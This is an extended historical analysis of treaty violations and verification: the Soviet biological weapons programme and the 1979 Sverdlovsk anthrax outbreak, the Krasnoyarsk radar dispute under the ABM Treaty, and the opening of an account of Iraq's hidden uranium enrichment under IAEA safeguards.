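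There is no serious doubt that the programme existed or that Soviet leaders lied about it, because ministers' own memoranda survive. Vitaly Katayev, a staff member of the party's Central Committee, kept them among his papers from the programme's last years, which are now in an archive at Stanford University. American scientists and officials also inspected Stepnogorsk in 1995. The accounts of the genetic work, and much of what is known about how the programme ran, are less certain because they come from the memories of former Biopreparat scientists. Some of them had defected, including Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad, and Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy director, who now uses the name Ken Alibek. Zilinskas, who interviewed many of these scientists with Leitenberg, warns that even the managers lacked the clearance to know about decisions at the top. Russia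 keeps the military's records closed, and when the officers who ran the programme have spoken of it, they have denied it.

Alibek's recollections call for particular caution. He has written that the Red Army used tularaemia against German troops at Stalingrad in 1942, a claim Leitenberg calls spurious. Leitenberg also rejects his account of germ warheads for the SS-18, a missile that could reach the United States. Alibek did not mention these warheads when American officials first questioned him, and US intelligence agencies do not believe they existed.

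### Why the Soviet Union broke the ban

One explanation is that Soviet leaders did not believe Nixon. Boris Petrovsky, the health minister, toured the former American weapons laboratories in August 1972 and complained that the visit had been superficial. KGB officers told Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme was continuing, and people in military circles said that Washington had moved the research into universities and companies. Many people in the Soviet programme may have believed this, but the heads of the intelligence services are less likely to have done so. Zilinskas thinks they must have seen reports that the American programme had closed but may not have passed them on, because military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to help generals get money from the Politburo, the party's ruling committee.

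American officials had also encouraged the suspicion. From about 1965, the FBI and the US Army used double agents to feed Moscow false information about American chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement, they also used the agents to claim that a secret offensive programme continued. The National Security Council and the CIA found out about the operation only in early 1971. It ended by the middle of that year, at about the time Soviet leaders were making their decision.

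The effect of the deception is disputed. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their history of the programme that it "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax work (quoted in *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, Bangor Daily News, 2012). In 2014 Leitenberg told Congress that it had not affected the decision to violate the convention. None of the former officials and scientists he interviewed had heard of it, and the available Central Committee papers do not mention it. The papers are weak evidence because they begin in 1986. The interviews are better evidence, although they did not include the military men most likely to have read the double agents' reports. Both judgements can be right if the false messages led the army to make more anthrax in a programme it would have had anyway.

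Nearly all the weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed named Yuri Ovchinnikov as the most influential person behind the new programme. Ovchinnikov, a chemist who rose quickly in the Academy of Sciences, was one of the Politburo's two scientific advisers. He knew how far Soviet biology had fallen behind and wanted money to catch up. Former colleagues credited him with the remark, possibly apocryphal, that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support anyone who offered it one weapon. According to Pasechnik, Ovchinnikov wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 to argue that the country needed genetically engineered weapons. Pasechnik had not seen the letter but knew of it from friends in the academy.

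Ovchinnikov's lobbying explains why the programme grew when it did and why it turned to genetics, but not why the army agreed. The General Staff believed that the United States was ahead in the arms race, and it usually tried to copy new American military technology. Soviet troops had also fought Chinese forces along the border in 1969. Ovchinnikov gave General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the biological programme since the 1950s, the argument he needed against officers who thought it useless. Brezhnev took little interest in military detail and left such choices to the Ministry of Defence. The people who ran the programme gained the most from the violation, as in the whaling industry.

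The lack of inspection made all this much safer. Zilinskas lists the good prospect of secrecy among six reasons for the decision. A later episode suggests what inspectors might have changed. In November 1986 the Politburo began to discuss getting rid of its germ weapons, because it expected the chemical weapons treaty then under negotiation to bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. It set a deadline of about 18 months for destroying the stockpiles and the machines that filled the bombs, but the military and Biopreparat won repeated extensions until 1990. Advanced research was to continue throughout, because Soviet leaders still meant to keep the ability to make new weapons.

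### The Sverdlovsk outbreak and the tainted-meat story

Sverdlovsk, now called Yekaterinburg, was an industrial city of 1.2 million people, 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. One of the three military institutes was there, on a site called Compound 19. In early April 1979 people in the south of the city began to develop fever, coughing and difficulty breathing. Those who died survived an average of three days after their first symptoms. Doctors confirmed on 11 April that the disease was anthrax, and new cases appeared until mid-May.

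Most of what is known about those weeks comes from *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994), which counts at least 66 deaths. City hospital No. 40 set aside wards for the sick. Workers buried the dead in one part of a cemetery, in coffins packed with chlorinated lime. Fire brigades washed trees and buildings, police shot stray dogs, and clinics vaccinated about 80 per cent of the 59,000 adults they considered eligible. Officials told residents that the cause was meat from infected animals, and guards at checkpoints burned uninspected meat coming from the south. The KGB took away the hospital records.

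A Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt printed the first report of the emergency in October 1979 and soon added rumours of a thousand deaths. American analysts then went back over satellite pictures and intercepted signals from that spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19 and of a visit by the Soviet defence minister. National technical means had recorded the emergency as it happened, but nobody had understood the evidence before the newspaper report.

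In March 1980, US intelligence agencies blamed the Sverdlovsk outbreak on an accident at the military facility (Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee, *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*). They judged that the facility had held more anthrax than any peaceful purpose required, and saw a "high probability" that it still had an active weapons programme. The State Department agreed that weapons stocks were involved, but thought the evidence too weak to show that the site was currently producing them. The Soviet news agency TASS replied in an article entitled "A Germ of Lying" that the outbreak was natural. This claim had some basis, since anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before 1917. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times, and Soviet diplomats answered that the Americans were damaging the convention.

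Some American scientists also had doubts. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against germ weapons, to review its evidence. Deaths had continued for weeks, but the agencies believed that inhaled anthrax killed within days, so they supposed that later victims had eaten meat from cattle infected by the same release. Meselson pointed out that the agencies' sources, who were mostly repeating what Soviet doctors had told them, described no intestinal anthrax. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. The same agencies had also accused Moscow over yellow rain, an alleged toxin weapon, and Meselson had taken part in research that helped discredit that charge.

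In 1988 he arranged for Soviet doctors to present their case in the United States. They described 79 patients with intestinal anthrax and 17 with anthrax of the skin. Of these 96 patients, 64 had died. He found their account plausible, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. He kept asking to visit the city, but the Soviet government refused until its collapse.

### How Meselson's team traced the release

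Meselson's team went to Yekaterinburg in June 1992 and again in August 1993. With the hospital records gone, they had to reconstruct the list of victims. The Russian government had compiled 68 names from KGB files to compensate the families. The researchers checked these against gravestones, hospital lists and the notes of pathologists who had carried out 42 autopsies and kept the evidence. The autopsies indicated that the victims had inhaled the spores. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin led interviews with survivors and with relatives and friends of the dead to find out where each patient had been in the days before falling ill. The team's final list had 77 patients, of whom 66 had died and 11 had survived.

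They then needed to know when the patients had been exposed. Nine of them neither lived nor worked in the affected part of the city, but five were army reservists who had attended daytime classes that week at Compound 32, a base next to Compound 19. The classes began at 8.30 am on Monday 2 April, and the men went home each evening. If they caught anthrax at the base, they must have been exposed during the day, and no earlier than that Monday.

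The researchers knew the home and workplace of 66 patients, living and dead. They marked on a map where each had probably been during the day that week. Fifty-seven fell in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres south-south-east from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Three more patients worked elsewhere but lived inside the strip. Three of the remaining six, a truck driver, a pipe layer and a telephone worker, had jobs that could have taken them there.

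Beyond the city, sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages, all on the line of the strip and the furthest 50 kilometres away. The city's airport reported the wind every three hours. Between Monday 2 April and the first human case on 4 April, the wind blew along this line only on the Monday, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. For the rest of April, it came from that direction in fewer than 2 per cent of the readings. The first animals with confirmed anthrax died on 5 April.

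Tainted meat could not easily explain this pattern. It would have had to reach people along a single narrow band that matched the wind on one particular day, including reservists from other parts of the city who were in the area only for a class. Meselson and his colleagues concluded that a cloud of spores had escaped from Compound 19 that Monday.

The length of the outbreak had puzzled both sides. General Valentin Yevstigneyev, a former manager of the military programme, was still arguing in a 1998 interview that a single release would have killed its victims within two or three days. But experiments on monkeys had shown that spores can lie in the lungs for weeks before they cause disease, and the last fatal case in Sverdlovsk began about six weeks after the release. The American agencies had been right about the source but partly wrong about how people caught the disease. They had supposed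 that later victims ate infected meat, and long incubation removed their reason for thinking so.

Meselson's team could only estimate that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of anthrax had escaped, a wide range because scientists disagree about how many spores it takes to kill a person. Experts from the old American weapons programme thought pounds must have escaped, and one of them recalled that he and others had "hooted" at the lower figure. The amount mattered because a laboratory might lose a gram while testing a vaccine, which the convention allowed. Alibek told Frontline, an American documentary series, that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. He also said that the compound had produced anthrax on an industrial scale. The map could show where the spores had come from, but other governments had to rely on people from inside the programme to learn why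 the army had made them.

### Pasechnik's defection and the Soviet denials

Pasechnik defected to Britain in late October 1989, fourteen and a half years after the convention came into force. Over several months he described Biopreparat's size and its genetic research to British officials, who shared the information with Washington. Both governments realised that they had greatly underestimated the programme. The case supports the claim that a large forbidden project can stay hidden for years, but no inspector had been looking for this one, and Western agencies had suspected several of its sites.

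Historians can follow the Soviet side through Katayev's papers. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes how the Foreign Ministry suggested in January 1990 that Moscow tell the West it was investigating the Sverdlovsk outbreak and offer to exchange some information. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said about having no biological weapons. The next day Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, withdrew the "unfortunate ambiguous wording".

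On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint protest and asked to settle the matter quietly. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for arms industries, sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a short history of the programme. It admitted some of the programme, left out or distorted other parts, and said that the Americans were doing similar work. Biopreparat and the commission that supervised the arms industry wrote the official reply, which Alibek's memoir calls "a lie from beginning to end". Alibek took the reply to the Foreign Ministry. According to Leitenberg's slides, Karpov told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true."

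Soviet denials continued for more than a year, although American and British leaders and diplomats raised the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. In August 1990 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, met James Baker, the US Secretary of State, with prepared talking points that included the sentence "We have no biological weapons" and an offer to let Americans visit any biological site named in a US memorandum. Shevardnadze hinted in his memoirs that he had been dishonest with Baker, and added that lying is always unproductive.

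Leitenberg is certain that Gorbachev knew the programme was illegal and denied it anyway. Hoffman is less certain what Gorbachev knew before Zaikov's letter, but after it Gorbachev could not claim ignorance. It is harder to say why Gorbachev, who gave up thousands of nuclear missiles and tanks, did not close the germ laboratories. Leitenberg points out that the military lied to Gorbachev too, and that in 1990 and 1991 he was losing Eastern Europe, facing food shortages and relying on hardliners in the army and the KGB. The British and American governments did not want to weaken him further.

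Western experts made their first visits to Soviet sites in January 1991. Their hosts denied any wrongdoing, but the visitors left more suspicious than when they arrived. Soviet officials toured American sites in return and accused the United States of continuing its own offensive work.

### Yeltsin's admission and the Trilateral Statement

Boris Yeltsin, who became leader of independent Russia at the end of 1991, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. In February 1992 he told President George H. W. Bush that the American accusations were true. In April he signed a decree committing Russia to comply with the convention. In May he said in a newspaper interview that the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause" of the outbreak.

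Two of the programme's managers, including Yevstigneyev, had advised Yeltsin to continue it. Yeltsin promised the Americans and the British that he would dismiss both managers, but he never did. He appointed another general from the old weapons establishment to head the commission on disarmament. Alibek defected later that year, as did another scientist from Pasechnik's old institute, and the United States and Britain concluded that work was still going on.

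Britain and the United States pressed Russia into signing the Trilateral Statement in Moscow in September 1992. Russia admitted in the statement that the violation had lasted until March of that year, and promised access to its biological sites, including those of the Ministry of Defence. British and American teams visited several sites between 1992 and 1994, and what they saw confirmed their suspicions, but they never got into the main military institutes.

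The agreement gave Russia the right to make its own visits, and Russian negotiators used this to stall. They insisted that all three countries first agree on definitions and detailed rules for visits to military sites. They also asked to see American military medical laboratories in other countries. Britain had opposed reciprocal visits from the start, and its objection was reasonable, because every Russian request gave Moscow another reason to delay. Clinton and his officials appealed to Yeltsin several times without success, and the talks ended in 1996. NTI also attributes the failure to other business that occupied all three governments.

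American and European programmes paid former weapons institutes to take up civilian research, which gave foreign visitors access to some sites that the statement had not opened. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Report Highlights Downside of Helping ex-Soviet BW Centres* (2000) puts American spending at $20 million since 1994, with another $220 million planned. US government auditors warned that the aid might preserve dangerous expertise, though they found that Russia generally let Americans into the non-military institutes that the United States supported. Leitenberg accepts that the Biopreparat and agricultural sites opened in this way went on to do legitimate work. He also finds that very little leaked to other countries. Ten or twelve Soviet specialists went to Iran, none of them from Biopreparat's main institutes.

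After the programme was exposed, the Soviet Union and Russia faced years of mostly private protest and then received aid. This is a discouraging answer to Iklé's question about what happens after detection. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia went back to claiming that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive. When Zilinskas wrote in 2016, the three military institutes were still closed to outsiders, and later attempts by members of the convention to add inspection to it had failed.

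### What the weapons were for

The programme could make hundreds of tons of anthrax, but the military significance of this violation is hard to judge because it is unclear what the army could have done with it. The weapons were spray tanks and cluster bombs for medium-range aircraft, which could reach Alaska but not the rest of the continental United States. If Leitenberg is right that no long-range missile carried germs, the likely targets were NATO forces and cities in Europe, or China.

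NTI gives a different account, in which Soviet planners meant to use plague and smallpox against American cities alongside nuclear weapons. Zilinskas and Leitenberg heard similar theories from former scientists, who suggested that the germs would kill survivors of a nuclear war. Other scientists thought the army would use milder agents to disable the defenders of ports and airfields, or deadly ones to offset China's larger population. None of these scientists was cleared to see the war plans, so they were guessing from what military colleagues had told them.

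There are reasons to doubt that the army had a clear plan for using the weapons. American researchers interviewed senior Soviet planners at length about their strategy between 1990 and 1993, but the words "biology" and "biological" do not appear in the two volumes of results. Extreme secrecy could explain this, since few people even on the General Staff knew about the programme. But secrecy also meant that the weapons could not deter anyone, because a weapon deters only an enemy who knows about it. The genetically engineered agents were ready by about 1990, when the Soviet alliance in Europe was breaking up. Leitenberg suspects that the military and the arms industry had kept building more, with no one above them to ask what it was for.

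The violation was still dangerous. NATO countries were badly prepared for an attack with agents they did not know about, and a surprise attack on Europe could have killed enormous numbers of people. It is doubtful, though, that biological weapons would have added much to a war that had already turned nuclear. Harold Brown's argument that a violation large enough to matter would be seen in time fails in one respect, because Western governments misjudged the programme's size even though it employed tens of thousands of people. The records that might show whether the programme ever gave the Soviet Union a lead it could have used are in the closed archives of the Russian Ministry of Defence.

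## The Krasnoyarsk radar and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1983 to 1992

The Soviet biological programme was easy to hide, but in the same years the Soviet Union also built a forbidden radar in the open in the middle of Siberia, as tall as a large office block. An American satellite photographed it in July 1983. Soviet officials could not deny that the radar existed, so for six years they gave a false account of its purpose. The radar was easy to detect, and most of the argument about the case concerns what the United States did next.

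### Why the treaty restricted radars

The ABM Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, banned each of them from defending its whole territory against long-range missiles. Each could have two sites with 100 interceptor launchers, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The Americans reasoned that neither side would strike first if it was sure of a devastating reply, and that a national defence might make a leader less sure. According to Koch and colleagues, Soviet leaders had other motives, because their interceptors were not yet good enough and a race in defences would have taken resources from their offensive missiles.

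Large radars were the hardest part of a national missile defence to build in secret. A country could make interceptors and small guidance radars out of sight, store them, and set them up quickly. But a large phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically instead of turning a dish, took the Soviet Union five to seven years to build, and satellites were almost certain to spot it. The treaty therefore limited these radars to give each side years of warning if the other began to break out of it.

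Both countries still wanted radars that would warn them of an attack, so Article VI(b) allowed each country to deploy new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward" (quoted in Nitze and Timbie, *Briefing Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President*, 1988). A radar on the coast that faces the sea can detect approaching warheads but loses them once they have passed. A radar far inland that faces across the country can track them closer to their targets and send their positions to interceptors.

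The treaty did not limit large radars that tracked satellites. American negotiators had asked for a right to approve such radars, and then for advance notice of them, but the Soviets refused both. A radar's legality could therefore depend on its purpose, as with germs under the Biological Weapons Convention. But a radar's shape and direction reveal a good deal about its purpose.

### How American satellites found it

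The radar stood at Abalakovo, a village north of the city of Krasnoyarsk, near the centre of the Soviet Union. The nearest border was about 760 kilometres to the south, but the antennas faced 40 degrees east of north, across the whole of eastern Siberia. An early-warning radar there broke both parts of the rule, because the site was not on the periphery and the radar did not face outward.

These measurements come from the National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a secret report by US government analysts of satellite photographs. When they first saw the transmitter, antenna modules already covered about three-quarters of its face. Comparing the site with similar radars, they estimated that work had begun two to two and a half years earlier. The receiver, in a separate building 840 metres away, was 95 metres long and would be about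 86 metres high. They thought the outside of both buildings could be finished by 1986.

Two years was a long time to miss something so large, but Koch and colleagues point out that American intelligence had no particular reason to search that region. The news soon came out. On 5 August 1983, the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983) reported that a satellite had found the radar on a routine sweep and complained that the Reagan administration had not protested.

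### The claim that it tracked spacecraft

The United States raised the issue of the radar a few months later in the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body that dealt with complaints under the treaty. The Soviet delegates answered that the radar would track objects in space, and that nobody could judge whether it complied until it was operating.

American analysts could test the first claim against radars whose purpose they already knew. The table combines their measurements of antenna tilt with wavelengths from *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002). All the radar names except Krasnoyarsk and Pechora are Western code names.

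| Soviet radar | Purpose | Tilt of antenna | Wavelength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk | disputed | 20° | 1.5–2 m |
| Pechora and similar sites | early warning | 20° | 1.5–2 m |
| Hen House, warning type | early warning | 20° | 1.5–2 m |
| Hen House, satellite type | satellite tracking | 20°, 40°, 60° and 80° | 1.5–2 m |
| Dog House and Cat House | Moscow missile defence | 25° | about 0.1 m |
| Pill Box | Moscow missile defence | 30° | about 0.01 m |

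A satellite tracker has to follow objects across the sky, so the Soviet ones combined antennas at several angles. The Krasnoyarsk antennas all had the low tilt of a warning radar, which looks towards the horizon, and they pointed at the one gap left in Soviet warning coverage. The design was nearly the same as that of the radar at Pechora, in northern Russia. Moscow had already admitted that the Pechora radar was for early warning, as a senator noted in the Congressional Record's *Introduction of Bills and Joint Resolutions*. Even critics of Reagan's arms control policy found the Soviet explanation unconvincing.

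Soviet warning radars and satellite trackers used the same band, so wavelength does not help settle that question. It is more useful for judging whether the radar could have directed interceptors. The width of a radar beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. Krasnoyarsk's 80-metre receiving antenna would have had a beam about 20 kilometres wide at a distance of 1,000 kilometres. At that distance, a 10-metre antenna using Pill Box's wavelength has a beam about one kilometre wide. Radars can locate a target to within less than their beam width, but Krasnoyarsk would still have been far less precise than the radars the Soviet Union built for missile defence.

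### Why the Soviet Union built it inland

In September 1979 the Soviet government approved a new network of warning radars. According to Podvig, the one near Krasnoyarsk was to cover the north-east. Former officials have said that planners first chose Norilsk, an Arctic city where a radar would have been lawful. But building on the permanently frozen ground there would have been difficult and expensive, and the site lacked the necessary road and rail links. Koch and colleagues report that the Defence Ministry, the ministry for radio electronics and the commission in charge of arms industries jointly proposed the inland site, and that the Politburo approved it. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, reportedly knew all about it.

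The CIA had reached the same conclusion in a secret report of June 1986, so the explanation does not rest only on officials who had helped to break the treaty and might well prefer to blame frozen ground. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) says the agency correctly identified both the radar's purpose, which was to close the warning gap, and the reasons for its location, which were transport and money. After the United States ended the treaty by withdrawing in 2002, Russia built a newer warning radar in the same district (*Voronezh-DM radar in Yeniseysk*, 2014), so the location evidently suited a warning radar. Some Pentagon officials never accepted the explanation about cost and thought the site had been chosen for directing interceptors.

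Soviet officials knew that the radar was illegal. Katayev, the Central Committee staff member whose papers also document the biological programme, wrote in an internal note in December 1986 that it "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b) because its antenna faced the interior (Katayev 1986). He also wrote that Soviet representatives had told the Americans many times that the radar was for monitoring space.

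The Soviet Union gained little from the violation. Podvig writes that the only American missiles that could have used the north-eastern gap were on submarines in the Pacific. Those missiles could not destroy Soviet forces in a first strike, so they were an unlikely weapon for a surprise attack. The planners took the risk because, according to former officials, they assumed that the United States would find the radar soon after work began and would treat it as a minor technical breach. In the calculation described earlier, a cheater who is caught in time loses its gain, but these planners expected to keep the radar even after being caught.

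### The congressional visit of 1987

In early September 1987 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, who wanted to reduce Soviet military secrecy, won permission to take a group of Americans to the site. The group included three Democratic congressmen (Thomas Downey, Bob Carr and Jim Moody), four staff members and two scientists. They spent four hours there, took about 1,000 photographs and brought home samples of the concrete.

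The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987) reported that the visitors found the radar shoddily built and at least two years from completion. They saw no sign that its walls could withstand a nuclear blast and thought it was unlikely ever to be useful for missile defence. They said it did not violate the treaty "at this time" because it was unfinished. Anthony Battista, an electronics expert on the staff of the House Armed Services Committee, thought it was most likely a warning radar, and not a very efficient one.

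Some of this reasoning was weak. The Christian Science Monitor's *Radar enigma* objected that the lack of a bunker proved little, because radars do not work well underground. The legal argument was worse, because if a radar broke the rule only once it was switched on, the other side would lose the years of warning the rule was meant to provide. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, made this point to Velikhov in 1987, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

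The visitors' military judgement has held up better. In 1988 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff also concluded that the radar alone was not a militarily significant violation. Reagan's science adviser, William Graham, disagreed, arguing that the radar and the lawful ones around the Soviet border could together form the base for a national missile defence. This was the most serious form of the American charge, but it depended on further steps the Soviet Union had not taken.

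### Six years of protest and bargaining

The United States repeatedly asked the Soviet Union to dismantle the radar. Reagan reported to Congress in January 1984 that it was "almost certainly" a violation, and he dropped the qualification in his next report, in February 1985. The Senate voted 93 to 2 in February 1987 to call for dismantlement. American officials wanted the transmitter and receiver buildings removed as well as the antennas. Nitze and Timbie explained that whatever remained must not let the Soviet Union build a forbidden radar there faster than the two sides had envisaged in 1972. They thought the power supply and some support structures might be allowed to stay under that test.

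The dispute soon became part of a larger one over missile defence. In March 1983 Reagan had announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which aimed to defend the United States against missiles, partly from space. The ABM Treaty restricted such defences, and supporters of SDI used the radar as evidence that Moscow was already preparing a national defence of its own. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985, wanted to preserve the treaty to restrain SDI, so the radar undermined his policy. He and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, tried to trade the radar for concessions.

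| Date | Soviet proposal or step | American response |
|---|---|---|
| October 1985 | Stop work if the United States stops work on its radars at Thule and Fylingdales | Refused |
| October 1987 | Halt construction for a year | Insisted on dismantlement |
| 1988 | Remove the equipment if both sides promise not to leave the ABM Treaty | Refused, since the buildings would remain |
| September 1988 | Turn the site into an international space centre | Refused |
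| September 1989 | Dismantle the radar without conditions | Accepted |

The 1985 proposal rested on a countercharge that the United States was itself violating the treaty by replacing old warning radars at Thule, in Greenland, and Fylingdales, in England, with phased arrays. In November 1987 Shevardnadze and five other senior officials signed a memorandum, *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, which argued that the treaty forbade such radars outside a country's territory. The United States replied that it already had warning radars at both places in 1972 and was only modernising them.

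The Soviet argument had some basis in the treaty's text. Neither site is on American territory, and Article VI(b) does not say whether replacing an old radar with a much more capable one counts as deploying a new one. But the cases were not equivalent, because the United States had not lied about what its radars were for, and its radars did not look across American territory. The Soviet leaders also treated the countercharge as a bargaining chip. Their memorandum suggested that both sides mothball all three radars and drop their complaints, and it held back an offer to remove the equipment at Krasnoyarsk as a last resort.

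In the summer of 1988, American officials debated whether to declare a material breach, which would have entitled the United States to suspend or end the treaty. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)* summarised the debate for Reagan. The Defense Secretary, the Attorney General and the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency favoured a declaration, while the Secretary of State, George Shultz, and the Joint Chiefs opposed it. Shultz thought that a declaration would look like preparation for leaving the treaty, and that the Soviet Union was in a better position to build defences quickly if the treaty ended. He also argued that pressure was working, since construction had stopped. Powell told Reagan that, five years after the radar was discovered, officials had still not found a suitable proportionate response. Reagan decided against the declaration.

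### Admission and demolition

Gorbachev wrote to President George H. W. Bush in September 1989 that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar unconditionally. On 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar, "the size of an Egyptian pyramid", was "to put it bluntly, a violation of the ABM treaty", as translated in The Harvard Crimson's *Soviet Minister Sees End to Warsaw* (1989). He said the leadership had needed four years to establish the facts.

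Hoffman calls this claim dubious because Shevardnadze had signed the memorandum of November 1987. The memorandum does not admit a violation and puts the word in quotation marks, so by itself it shows only that he knew the American case in detail. Katayev's note is stronger evidence because it shows that Central Committee staff had plainly acknowledged the breach almost three years before the speech. Koch and colleagues add that Gorbachev and Shevardnadze hardly used the space-tracking story in private talks with the Americans, which suggests they did not believe it.

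Demolition had not begun by February 1990, and a year later it was slower than the United States had hoped. In April 1992 the Bush administration agreed in principle to let Russia turn what remained into a furniture factory. By February 1993 workers had cut the receiver building from 19 storeys to five. American officials never saw any sign of the factory, and commercial satellite pictures from 2017 show that the radar was completely gone.

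### Successful verification and weak enforcement

The evidence that the treaty's verification worked is strong. American analysts found the radar about three years before they expected its exterior to be finished, and they worked out its purpose from photographs without Soviet help. The radar was exposed two years or a little more after work on it began, and it never operated. The whaling fraud took about 45 years to be exposed, but the radar gives little support to the claim that cheats stay hidden for a long time.

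Graham objected that early detection helps only if the other side uses the time. Construction continued for four years after the discovery, and he wrote that by 1988 it had already substantially reduced American warning. Soviet inefficiency made this less dangerous. In 1987 the congressional visitors thought the radar was still two years from completion, and Podvig notes that its sister radars went into service five years late.

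The Soviet Union also faced little penalty for the violation. In May 1986 Reagan stopped observing the limits of the unratified SALT II missile treaty, but he was responding to Soviet violations in general. Koch and colleagues found no penalty designed for the radar and no sign that officials considered economic sanctions. In March 1987 Reagan said that compliance with existing agreements was an "essential prerequisite" for new ones, and nine months later he signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The United States then said it would not conclude START, the treaty on long-range weapons, while the radar stood. By 1990 the Bush administration had privately settled for reasonable progress on demolition. The Soviet Union lost the radar and the money it had spent, but this was barely a penalty and close to what Iklé called a restorative measure.

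As long as the radar stood, it gave Americans who wanted to build missile defences a reason to abandon the treaty. This may have been the most serious consequence for the Soviet Union, though Washington did not plan it. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* observed in 1989 that Shevardnadze's admission had removed this argument, as he no doubt intended.

Koch and colleagues attribute the outcome mainly to American persistence and secondly to Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West and tighter control of his army. The two causes are hard to separate because the United States made the same demand of Gorbachev's predecessors for less than two years. Gorbachev's openness alone does not explain the result, since his government was still denying in 1990 that it had biological weapons. Western governments protested about those weapons too, but had no photograph of them to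 publish.

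## Iraq's secret nuclear programme under inspection, to 1991

American satellites could find the Krasnoyarsk radar because it stood in the open, but regular inspections on the ground missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre about twice a year while Iraqi scientists elsewhere on the same site tried to enrich uranium for a bomb. The agency discovered this work only in 1991, after Iraq had lost a war and the United Nations had given inspectors far wider powers.

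### What Iraq promised and what inspectors checked

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 as a state without nuclear weapons and promised not to make or acquire any. Its safeguards agreement took effect in February 1972. In the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iraq and the Agency* (1973), Iraq accepts safeguards on "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" on its territory. In practice, this material meant uranium, thorium and plutonium. The IAEA had the right and the obligation to see that safeguards covered all of it.

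The stated aim of safeguards was the "timely detection" of any diversion of "significant quantities" to weapons. Bunn's *International Safeguards* gives the thresholds as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. These amounts are roughly what a first bomb might need.

Inspectors checked Iraq's own accounts of its nuclear material and formally reported how much material they could not account for in each area. The accounts covered uranium only once it was pure enough to make into fuel or enrich, so mines and ore mills were exempt. Iraq could also object to individual inspectors, and the agency could ask only for the minimum information it needed.

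A state's declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. A state that has three stores of uranium and accurately reports two of them has made a correct but incomplete declaration. According to Pursuit's *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections* (2022), South Africa proposed in the original negotiations to restrict safeguards to declared material. The other delegations refused because a state that meant to cheat could leave material out of its declaration.

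In practice, inspectors checked only whether declarations were correct. Findlay (2021), in *Transforming IAEA Safeguards Culture*, traces this habit to the agency's early years. Rudolf Rometsch, the first head of its safeguards department, recalled that after the negotiations of 1970 "looking for clandestine activities was out of the question". The agency could request a special inspection if it lacked the information to judge compliance, but officials believed governments would object. The agency's rules also kept inspectors from officially using press reports or intelligence. No state had yet committed a major violation, which seemed to confirm that the system worked.

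Few people questioned why inspectors verified only declared material. Roger Howsley, who worked for British Nuclear Fuels, once told his boss that he did not understand the practice, since nobody would divert material they had declared. His boss tapped him on the head and said he would eventually understand.

### The programme after the Osirak strike

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, shortly before it was due to start. Israel believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium for weapons, which Iraq has always denied. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997), written by a former inspector, is the fullest account of what Iraq did next. It is based on captured Iraqi documents, official declarations and interviews.

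Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who led the enrichment programme, told inspectors that Iraq could not have carried it out without the Israeli attack. He had an obvious interest in blaming Israel, and Iraqi scientists had been studying enrichment before the attack. But Iraq formally decided to enrich uranium only after the attack, in late 1981, when it also decided to keep any unsafeguarded work strictly secret.

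Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and Iraq wanted to raise this to 93 per cent. It tried at least five methods and spent more than $1 billion on them. Its first choice was electromagnetic separation, which sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. Lighter atoms curve more tightly than heavier ones, so collectors can catch the two separately. The United States had used such machines, called calutrons, to enrich the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, and later declassified much of the technology. Iraqi planners liked the method because the technical literature was public, the main equipment was not on export control lists, and the machines had no fast-moving parts.

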